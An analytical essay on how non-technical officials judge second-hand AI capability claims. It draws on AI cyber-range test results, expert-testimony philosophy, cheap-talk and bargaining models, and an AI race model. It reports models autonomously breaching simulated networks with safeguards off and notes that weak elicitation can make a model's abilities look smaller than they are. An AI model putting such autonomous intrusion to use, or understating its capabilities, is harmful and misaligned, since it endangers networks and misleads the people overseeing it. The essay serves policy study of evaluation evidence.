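# Whether policymakers without technical training can judge AI capability claims, and what second-hand expertise does to international negotiation

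## What an AI capability claim says and how it reaches an official

An AI capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a given thing under given conditions. Governments rely on such claims when they delay a model's release, warn companies about cyberattacks, restrict chip sales or negotiate limits on AI with each other. Most of the ministers, security officials and diplomats who make these decisions are non-technical officials, meaning they could not run or check an AI test themselves. They work from second-hand assessments, which are judgements that reach them through at least one intermediary that did not do the testing, such as an adviser, a briefer, an agency or an allied government. How well they can judge these assessments is open to dispute, as is what happens when two governments negotiate and neither delegation can check the other's claims or its own.

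Most claims start with developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the leading models and test them before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation set up in 2023, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years or so. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. METR is a research non-profit best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Intelligence agencies gather information on foreign systems and brief their own leaders. One of them, Britain's GCHQ, includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and the public.

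### One claim taken apart

Suppose a briefing note contains the sentence "This model can break into a defended company network unaided." The sentence is invented, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a similar result. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack. It imitates the systems of a fictional research company, with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models got in on every run they completed.

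Anyone judging the invented sentence needs to know at least seven things. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) report them for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model.

| What one must know | The answer for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| The task | Gain administrative control of the research section of a small network with no cloud services and no real users |
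| The elicitation (the effort testers put into getting the best performance) | The goal and no further guidance; a median run used 73.1 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes |
| The safeguards | Off |
| The defenders | Automated protection software, but no security team watching or responding |
| The cost | $168 and 15.4 hours for the median run; $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes for the best |
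| The number of runs | 12, all successful |
| The comparison with people | The "five months" in press reports is the time AISI took to build the range, not the time a human attacker would need |

Two words in the briefing note look wrong against this record. "Defended" suggests that people were watching for attacks, but Zero Energy had only passive security measures. "Unaided" is true in that no human helped during the run, but a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if an attacker already had a foothold (they still had no passwords). A fair version would be that the model, with its safeguards off and a head start, took over a small, hardened but unmonitored network in all twelve attempts, for about $168 each. These conditions narrow the claim a good deal, but the result should still worry a minister.

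Some conditions matter to one decision and hardly at all to another. AISI's cyber team gave one of the two sentences in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) to the missing safeguards. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure may matter more than anything in the table to an official worried about criminals with ordinary accounts, but it is irrelevant to one worried about a foreign state with a comparable model of its own.

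Elicitation works in the other direction, making claims that a system *cannot* do something much weaker than claims that it can. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's range "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at such attacks, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, and that results were still improving as testers allowed more tokens. A later version of the same model then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had concluded from the first result that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been out of date, even though no new product had appeared.

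### Ceilings, floors, harm and forecasts

A ceiling claim describes the best a system can do, and a floor claim describes what it does dependably. The two can differ widely for the same system on the same task. A model that succeeds on one try in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so "it solved the task" and "it usually fails" can both be correct. The ceiling matters for an attacker who can easily keep trying, while the floor matters for a hospital or an army that wants to use the system.

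Testers publish both the share of tasks a model solved at least once and its average success rate, often side by side. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges (91%) at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer attack scenarios. The tasks differ, so the counting method explains only part of the gap, but a briefer with room for one figure could honestly choose either. Even a perfect score leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model with a true rate of 78% would succeed twelve times out of twelve about one time in twenty.

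The word "floor" has a second use. Thesis9 reports that AISI wants readers to take the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much and could probably do more with better tools, bigger budgets or human steering. A listener could mistake this remark about how much the models might achieve at their best for a promise of dependable performance.

Both kinds of claim differ from forecasts and from claims about harm, which depend on what people have actually done with a system. British and allied warnings during 2026 show how easily these are confused. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, forecast that AI would transform cyber operations and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months". On 3 November, experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation,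 according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC made a claim about harm, saying it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

Zero Energy appeared one week later. The NCSC attributed the rise in attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and it found attackers using no new weaknesses. The attacks are therefore poor evidence about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, as are the Zero Energy runs about why attacks rose in the autumn. A busy minister might naturally connect the two and conclude that attacks are rising because AI models can break into networks.

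### From the tester to the negotiator

A claim can pass from the tester to the company's report, then to a state evaluator or the press, an adviser, a briefing note, a minister, and finally the minister's foreign counterpart. Some claims skip steps, and few leave a public trace at every step.

Company reports tend to add a label. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's own scale, and AISI has said its results support that rating. Such a label is useful, but people repeat it much more readily than the conditions under which the model was tested. A foreign official who hears "Critical" may not know that OpenAI wrote the scale.

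One case shows unusually clearly how a claim passes from state evaluator to minister, because both the evaluator's and the minister's texts are public. The evaluator's text, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The estimate applies to an 80% success rate on a narrow set of self-contained exercises, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had timed human experts on a little over a third of those exercises and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models had since beaten the trend by a wide margin, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.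 It stressed that the curve was not a prediction.

On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, gave Parliament the finding in one sentence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) said that the cyber tasks leading models could "reliably complete" had doubled in length every five months since late 2024, and that the "most recent models" were well above that trend.

This is a fair summary for a single sentence. The rounding is harmless, since a doubling time of 4.7 months means growth of about 5.9 times in a year and five months means about 5.3 times, while AISI's previous estimate of eight months would have meant only 2.8. "Reliably" here means four times out of five. Leaving out that the exercises were narrow is more serious, because "cyber tasks" suggests the full range of hackers' work and AISI's set covers only some of it. But leaving out the token cap makes the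 danger look smaller, because AISI imposed the cap to keep results comparable and says it understates what the models can do. "Most recent models" can also mean either the latest two or the majority of recent ones. Someone who read only the minister's sentence could not tell whether the omissions made the danger look larger or smaller.

A capability claim can keep its conditions when it is summarised, if someone states them briefly enough. The British government's press notice for AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), kept the main condition: "These are controlled tests, not real-world use".

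Press coverage loses more of the original claim and also adds to it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put the fastest run in the headline and the median, about three times as long, in the text. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) attributed that time to "models", although only one run by one model achieved it; the other model's median was 42.6 hours. In Poland, Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had taken five hours to break British defences that experts had spent months building, although the target was a simulated company.

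The results of an earlier British test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed through one more intermediary. The South Korean outlet Digital Today took its story from CoinPost, a blockchain news site, which had taken it from AISI. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 scored "higher" than Mythos Preview, at 71.4% against 68.6%, but printed no margin of error beside the figures, and the gap means little without one. It also said the second part of the test simulated a real network's defences, whereas AISI says its ranges at that stage lacked active defenders and defensive tools. Either outlet could have introduced the change.

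Security agencies add their own judgement to test results, which is their job. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The test used a network without cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. The NCSC had helped review the range and sees attacks that AISI does not, so it may well have good grounds for the wider statement. But it presents measurement and judgement in the same tone, which makes them hard for a minister to tell apart.

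Advisers and briefing notes are the hardest links to observe because governments rarely publish their advice. A one-page note has little room for disagreement among testers, so it probably leaves dissent out, and an adviser's own interests may shape what it includes. The concern about advisers' interests has come up in Parliament. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Narayan from the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked how confident the government was in developers' own safety testing before release. She also objected that Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Her complaint was about ARIA's independence, not his earlier advice, but his move shows that someone who explains AI to a prime minister can be speaking for an AI developer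 a few years later.

The last person to receive the claim is the minister's foreign counterpart, who has the minister's statement, the headlines and a file from their own intelligence service, and who must also wonder why the other side is sharing the claim. Agreement between governments is less reassuring than it looks, because both may be relying on the same evidence. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that China's top intelligence official had voiced concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes. This confirms the Five Eyes' view only if Chinese analysts reached theirs through their own tests rather than by reading Western reports.

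### Acting early or late

A claim may reach an official undistorted but at a bad time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks builds up slowly. Officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work or do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

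In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they "could not exclude" that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They meant that their tests had not ruled this out. Someone more worried about the risk can easily repeat the statement as "the model can help make weapons", and someone more skeptical as "there is no proof that it can".

Waiting does not always bring better evidence either. An official who declined to act on AISI's doubling time of eight months in November 2025 would have seen a figure of 4.7 months by February and, by May, two models that fitted neither figure. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap": results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. A related problem, construct validity, is whether a test measures the ability in its title at all. Bommasani, Singer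 and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, see no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet, and would have officials draw on history, modelling and simulation as well as observed harm. They sum up their approach as "trust but verify", which leaves open who verifies claims for a minister who cannot. The dilemma is also more serious for some measures than others. Telling companies to patch their software sooner does little harm if the warning proves wrong, whereas a treaty limit or an export ban is hard to reverse.

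Three questions need separate answers. The first is whether the official can judge the claim, for instance by noticing that "defended" meant software and no guards. The second is whether the official can judge the source, and know when to believe AISI, a company or a foreign ministry without being able to follow the test. The third is whether the minister hears roughly what the tester found. A person can judge the claim badly and the source well, as most patients do with their doctors. Narayan may have been right to trust AISI, and a member of Parliament may have been right to trust Narayan, but even a skilled member could not have learned about the token cap from his sentence.

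## Theory: choosing between experts, and what messages lose on the way

A member of Parliament who took Narayan's word about AISI's findings believed something without seeing the evidence for it. Philosophers disagree about how far such a belief can be rational. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that it can be, on one condition.

Hardwig imagines that A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons bear only on whether A knows the subject, so they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig argues that B can still believe the claim rationally, because otherwise a great many beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the problem would grow as the society learned more. B may also trust A on the word of C, as long as this chain of authority ends with someone who has the evidence.

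Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that a layman should defer to experts. The layman may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are any good. A patient, for example, should not read up on an illness and then make the diagnosis. Hardwig makes an exception where the layman has grounds to suspect the expert's interests or honesty. When even the best experts disagree, he thinks a layman must either suspend belief or, where that is impossible, decide on grounds that are admittedly not rational. A minister deciding whether to ask a company to delay a model often faces such disagreement and cannot suspend belief, because letting the release go ahead is also a decision.

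### Five signs for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig was too pessimistic. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking that one expert's case is better than another's. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

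Suppose one expert tells an official that a new model can break into defended company networks unaided. A second expert tells her that the result reflects weak defences and a head start, and she cannot run the test herself.

Their arguments will contain some statements that she can check, which Goldman calls exoteric, and many that she cannot, which he calls esoteric. Our official can confirm that the testers switched off the safeguards by asking, but she cannot check whether 73 million tokens was a generous budget. She can still watch how the two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more, even if she cannot judge the answers. But a fluent speaker can look like a knowledgeable one, as Goldman notes well-coached witnesses do. An official who gets a one-page note with both views in it also loses this sign, because she does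 not see the exchange.

Credentials are the next easiest evidence to use. They record the agreement of the people who awarded them, so they are only as reliable as those people's knowledge. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but little proven expertise. AI capability claims pose a different problem because they span several fields. Neither a doctorate in machine learning nor a career in network security qualifies someone to judge both how hard it is to take over a power station and how much better a model would do with more tokens.

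An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing experts' interests helps a novice choose between them when only one has an interest, but not when both do. An AI company can attract customers by seeming capable but can face restrictions if it seems dangerous, and a researcher funded to study AI's dangers has an interest too. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating evidence to outsiders to win funding. A novice would find such a bias very hard to detect, since every expert she consulted would have it.

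Goldman puts most hope in track records, because a novice can check an expert's past answers once they have become obvious. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. He admits that novices often have no access to the record. AI adds further difficulties. Many capability claims are yes-or-no, so people can get them right by guessing. If 32 people each guess five coin tosses, on average one will get all five right. The system being judged also changes, as Mythos Preview did between its failure and its success on Cooling Tower. And a warning that leads a company to add safeguards may never be tested, since nobody sees what would have happened without them.

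Our official could still make some use of track records by asking each expert to state now what result would prove them wrong, and by when. AI results arrive quickly enough for her to learn something from this before she leaves office.

### When agreement counts

The remaining sign, agreement from other experts, is the one people misuse most often. Goldman uses a little probability theory to show when people are wrong to feel surer of a claim after hearing it from three places.

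A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, the ratio for the pair is the product of two terms:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

The first term is X's own contribution and the second is what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, both parts of the second term are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y takes X's word only 40% of the time, but does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. The second term is then 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

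When expert Y agrees with expert X, the agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been more likely to notice a problem if X were wrong. That can happen because Y ran a separate test, or because Y checked X's reasons for faults and found none. The official should therefore ask the agreeing experts how they reached their view. If a ministry, a newspaper and an ally have all relied on the same company report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that report. AISI's support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating is stronger evidence than a repetition of the rating would be, because AISI ran its own tests, although on a model that OpenAI supplied.

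Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can count in at least one ordinary case. If Y chose X out of several possible authorities, and tends to choose well, then Y's trust is evidence about X. For example, if an intelligence service relies on AISI's results after comparing several testers' past work, its choice gives its minister some evidence that AISI is reliable. Goldman's equation covers this case, since such a follower is more likely to have chosen an authority who is right. But it does mean that when several people got a claim from the same source, one should also ask why they all chose that source.

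*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) raises a broader objection, that trying to assess the reliability of rival experts will not reliably leave a novice with a better-justified judgment. This may be too pessimistic for an official with a staff, who can call both experts and commission a third, but it seems about right for someone with only a briefing note and ten minutes to read it.

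### A more hopeful answer, for settled sciences

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, believed that anyone with a high-school education and an internet connection could judge scientific claims reasonably well. That person has to judge whether the people making a claim are expert, honest and responsible, and then whether the trustworthy ones agree.

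Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, to people who publish research in the field and finally its leaders. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest and misleading use of statistics. She defines responsibility as answering to other inquirers. Someone who repeats a publicly refuted claim without replying to the refutation fails this test, and an onlooker can see that without understanding the science. Her example is a denier of evolution who asks for transitional fossils, hears a list of them leading up to modern whales, and repeats that there are none.

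She tried the method on global warming, using almost nothing but Wikipedia, and it clearly worked. One survey cited there reported that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to it. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory. A petition against it had 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* contacted a sample of 30 of them, it found one active researcher.

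Many Americans nevertheless got the answer wrong, and Anderson thinks the reason was their disposition. She cites an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and credentials of fictitious climate authors. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. Officials have values too, and nothing in the theory suggests that those values affect their judgment of experts any less.

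The larger difficulty in applying Anderson's method to AI is that it needs a consensus. Until there is one, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment, which repeats Hardwig's advice and is no more useful to a minister. Some of her criteria would also work badly for AI. She treats publicity before peer review, and refusal to reveal methods, as signs of irresponsibility. But AI developers and state evaluators regularly publish results on their own websites within days of a model's release, and hold back details that would help attackers. These criteria would therefore count against nearly everyone in the field, and could not help an official choose between them. The test of responsibility is easier to apply, since an official with no training can recognise AISI's disclosure of its own setup mistake as a good sign. The Reuters Institute (2026) now offers Anderson's criteria to journalists as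 rules of thumb, which is probably how they should be treated.

### What a chain does to a test result

So far the official has heard the experts directly. Usually she hears them through other people, and we can estimate roughly what is lost that way.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A tester who is right 90% of the time, whether or not a model has the ability, then tells her directly that this one does. That result is nine times as likely if the model has the ability (90%) as if it lacks it (10%). Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 4 by 9 gives 9 to 4, so she should now put the chance at 69%.

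In the next case, an intermediary relays the tester's message but, through haste or misunderstanding, reverses it 10% of the time, so that "can" becomes "cannot" or vice versa. If the model has the ability, the official hears "can" 82% of the time, because tester and intermediary are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. If the model lacks it, she hears "can" 18% of the time. The ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6, so hearing "can" should raise her belief that the model has the ability to only 53%.

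| How the official hears "it can" | Likelihood ratio | What she should believe |
|---|---|---|
| From the tester | 9 | 69% |
| Through one intermediary | 4.6 | 53% |
| Through two in a row | 3.1 | 44% |
| Through three in a row | 2.4 | 37% |
| From two separate intermediaries who both heard the same tester | 8.1 | 67% |
| From two independent testers, both directly | 81 | 95% |

The tester was 40 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, and each intermediary removes a fifth of what remains of that advantage. After three intermediaries, only about half of it reaches the official, even though everyone in the chain is honest and mostly accurate.

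She can make two mistakes. If she treats a message that came through three people as if she had heard it from the tester, she will be 69% confident in it when she should be 37% confident. If she hears about one test twice and counts it as two tests, she will be 95% confident when the evidence justifies 69% at most. The second mistake is more dangerous because she will feel that she has checked the claim carefully.

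Hearing the same result by a second route helps somewhat, as the fifth line of the table shows. The second intermediary provides a check on the first one's mistakes and brings her back almost to 69%, but no number of routes from one tester can take her above that figure.

Long chains also weaken reassurance. A direct report that the model *cannot* do the thing should lower her belief from 20% to about 3%. The same report passed through three intermediaries should lower it only to about 9%.

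This arithmetic rests on assumptions that are partly wrong for AI. It treats a claim as one word that is either right or reversed, but real summaries mostly lose conditions, such as a token cap or the absence of defenders. It also assumes that errors are random, but intermediaries may lean one way. An intermediary might, for example, pass on every "can" but turn 10% of "cannots" into "cans" to be on the safe side. An alarm from this person should raise the official's belief only to 54%, but a reassurance should change it as much as one from the tester would, because this person never invents reassurances. Whether people in chains err at random or in one direction is a question for experiments. Finally, the official in the example knows how many people were in the chain and how reliable each of them was. A real official may not know that there was a chain, and a link to the tester's own report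 would help her more than any calculation.

### Senders who want something

The intermediaries above were careless but had no aims of their own. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed person will reveal to a listener when the two disagree slightly about what the listener should do. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending them and the listener cannot check them.

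Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, such as how dangerous an AI system is, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The official wants her response to equal the danger. Her adviser knows the danger exactly and wants a response that is higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one that person wanted.

The adviser cannot credibly report the exact number. If the official believed such reports, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would know this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add more, and so on until the reports meant nothing. The official can still believe a vague message. With a bias of 0.1, the most the adviser can credibly tell her is whether the truth lies below or above 0.3. If she hears "below", she responds with 0.15, the middle of that range,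 and if she hears "above", she responds with 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either message suits that adviser equally well. An adviser who sees less than 0.3 prefers to say "below" and one who sees more prefers to say "above", so neither gains by lying.

In general, the cut comes at one half minus twice the bias. It reaches zero when the bias is 0.25, and from there on the official learns nothing, even though the adviser knows everything and still shares most of her concerns. Smaller biases allow finer messages, so a bias of 0.05 makes three categories possible, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47.

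The categories are unequal in width. An adviser who leans towards alarm can report a small danger fairly precisely, but a large one only vaguely. With a bias of 0.1, "above" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. This may be one reason why warnings about AI tend to sound alike. If an official knows that her agency always wants more caution than she does, "serious" from that agency has to cover a wide range of dangers.

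Garbling only does harm among honest people, but it can help a little when the adviser is biased. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura 2007) adds a small chance that a message goes astray. With a bias of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 in 126, the adviser can sustain three categories instead of two, and the official's expected loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. The official knows that a low message may be an error, so she responds to it more strongly than she otherwise would, which is what the adviser wanted anyway. For biases between 0.25 and 0.5, noise makes some communication possible where there was none. These results don't justify careless briefing, because the gain in the worked case is under 3% and depends on everyone knowing the error rate.

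Crawford and Sobel's account of cheap talk makes three assumptions that are doubtful for AI. It assumes that the official knows the size and direction of the sender's bias, but even the direction is unclear for an AI developer, since calling a model dangerous can both invite regulation and advertise the product. It assumes a single conversation, whereas advisers and agencies talk repeatedly and have reputations to lose. The most doubtful assumption is that nobody can check what the sender says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach, due to Grossman and Milgrom, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under that approach, senders disclose a surprising amount. The company with the best safety result publishes it, the next best publishes to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on, until officials can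 infer that a company that stays silent has a bad result.

AI claims fall between the two cases. A state evaluator with access to a model can rerun a test, so a company would be foolish to invent a score. But a company's silence implies a bad result only if everyone knows that it has a result, and it may not have run the test. It can also run the test with little effort to draw out the model's abilities, and truthfully report that the model failed. Claims about a rival government's secret systems are much closer to cheap talk.

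An official may do better by asking several people who have a stake in her decision. Lu (2017) finds that it helps to consult advisers with small and opposite biases, although she still won't learn everything. Ambrus and Lu are more optimistic about cases where the range of possible truths is very wide, and find that several experts together can then reveal far more than any one of them. Both results concern experts who each observe the matter directly. If two advisers with opposite biases have read the same company report, consulting both can correct for their biases but not for mistakes in the report.

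### Biased advisers and mediators

Even if bias destroys information, Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision-maker may prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, even when the biased adviser is no easier to consult. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

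An example with invented numbers shows why. An official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and will delay it only if that chance rises above 50%. A neutral adviser is right 90% of the time. If this adviser says "delay", her estimate rises to only 32% and she still releases the model, so the advice cannot change her decision. Another adviser, who strongly favours release, says "delay" for 40% of dangerous models and only 1% of safe ones. If this second adviser says "delay", her estimate rises to 68% and she delays the model.

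The biased adviser here shares the official's leaning. Calvert shows that it can be sensible for leaders to surround themselves with like-minded advisers, although people usually see this as a weakness. It is sensible only for someone with a strong prior view. An official who began at 50% would decide correctly 90% of the time with the neutral adviser and about 70% of the time with the enthusiast.

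The adviser in this example follows a fixed habit, which the official knows. An adviser who knew how much weight "delay" carried might start to use it strategically. Policymakers can also influence what they are told. According to *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), the information that others supply to a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on the policymaker's bias. A minister known to want good news about national AI champions could hear a lot of it from people who began with no view.

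*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a chain of people who each have a stake in the outcome and can talk only to the next person. If nobody randomises between messages, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference, less information can get through when an intermediary is more biased, and adding intermediaries never helps. If people do randomise, none of these results holds, and an intermediary can sometimes help.

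In the earlier example, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 could say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the official responded with 0.15 or 0.65. Suppose a briefer who knows only the adviser's message now carries it to the official. On hearing "below", a briefer with a bias of 0.2 wants a response of 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so passes the message on faithfully. A briefer with a bias of 0.3 wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, and so says "above" whatever the message was. The official then learns nothing. One person with this bias would have the same effect in a longer chain, whether they came first or last.

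It also follows that biased briefers report rough categories more reliably than exact figures. A briefer with a bias of 0.2 who can report an exact number will always prefer one slightly higher than the truth. When there are only two categories, the smallest possible lie exaggerates more than the briefer wants. This is a point in favor of company labels such as "Critical".

A government might respond by redesigning the reporting chain. Migrow, in *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information*, studied a manager who can choose who reports to whom, and found that the best arrangement groups people with similar biases. Under simple conditions, the best arrangement has a single intermediary who reports to the manager. This intermediary combines what different employees know, so the extra step has no such benefit when there is only one test result to report.

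In negotiations between governments, a mediator may carry the message. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, considered a mediator who advises one side to make concessions because the other is prepared to fight. Such advice can prevent a war if it is true and the listener believes it. Kydd mentions the Falklands, where Argentina would presumably not have started the crisis had it known that Britain would fight. But a neutral mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to give this advice even when it is false, as a 2002 Harvard Gazette note on Kydd's theory explained. The listener knows this and ignores the advice. To be believed, the mediator has to be partly on the listener's side, and therefore unwilling to recommend an unnecessary concession.

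Kydd's argument raises a problem for the idea of a neutral international body that tells each government how strong the other's AI is. If the body's staff want above all to prevent a race, Washington may suspect them of exaggerating Chinese abilities to make it cautious, and Beijing may suspect them of exaggerating American ones. By Kydd's reasoning, each government would more readily believe a close ally. But his argument, like Crawford and Sobel's, assumes that no one can check the messages. The staff's preferences matter much less if both governments can also test the model themselves, though they matter as much as Kydd says when the system is a military secret.

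### Bargaining over what only one side knows

Kydd was building on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to find it. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it.

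Suppose two governments, A and B, are dividing something worth 100 points, and that if talks fail they compete and each loses 10 points in doing so. A strong B would win 70 points in the competition and have 60 left after that loss. A weak B would win 40 and have 30 left. B knows whether it is strong, but A does not. A can offer 60, which B will always accept, and keep 40. Or it can offer 30. A weak B will accept, leaving A with 70, but a strong B will refuse, and A will end up with only 20 after competing. Offering 30 gives A more on average whenever A thinks the chance of a strong B is below 60%. B cannot convince A by announcing that it is strong, since a weak B would make the same announcement.

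Applied to this example, the chain calculation shows that a modest loss of reliability can remove all the benefit of a good test. Suppose A starts with a 20% estimate that B is strong, and A's tester is right 90% of the time. If A hears the finding directly from the tester, a positive result raises A's estimate to 69%, past the threshold, and A makes the safe offer. Talks then fail only when B is strong and the test missed it, which happens 2% of the time. With one intermediary in between, a positive result raises the estimate only to 53%, below the threshold. A then gambles whatever it hears, and talks fail 20% of the time, just as they would without a test. Two separate intermediaries reporting on the same test reduce the failure rate to about 5%. The exact figures depend on where the threshold lies.

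In Fearon's account, one side really has the private information. In AI, each government may rely on second-hand assessments for its own systems nearly as much as it does for the other's. If both leaders hear from their own companies that they are the strong party, each will expect to win 70 of the 100 points and want at least 60, so no settlement can satisfy both. Both leaders can be sincere. In the US-China talks, for instance, an American official may honestly repeat a company's mistake about American models, and a Chinese listener who is good at spotting liars will not notice anything wrong.

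Fearon's other main explanation applies to AI even when both sides are well informed. A side that expects to be much stronger later will find it hard to convince its rival that it won't use that strength, so the rival may prefer to act now. If AI capabilities double in months, an agreement that suits both sides at signing may suit only one a year later.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

Learning as much as possible about each other may not make governments safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) that a race to build the first very powerful AI can become more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other's capabilities.

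In one model of an AI race, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everybody's. In the model, the danger increases when teams have more of this information.

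The simplest version has two teams, with capability and safety both running from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either side's capability, both choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, because with any more the rival could win by cutting its own safety. A lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. The average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67%. The average risk is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability, so in this version all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability.

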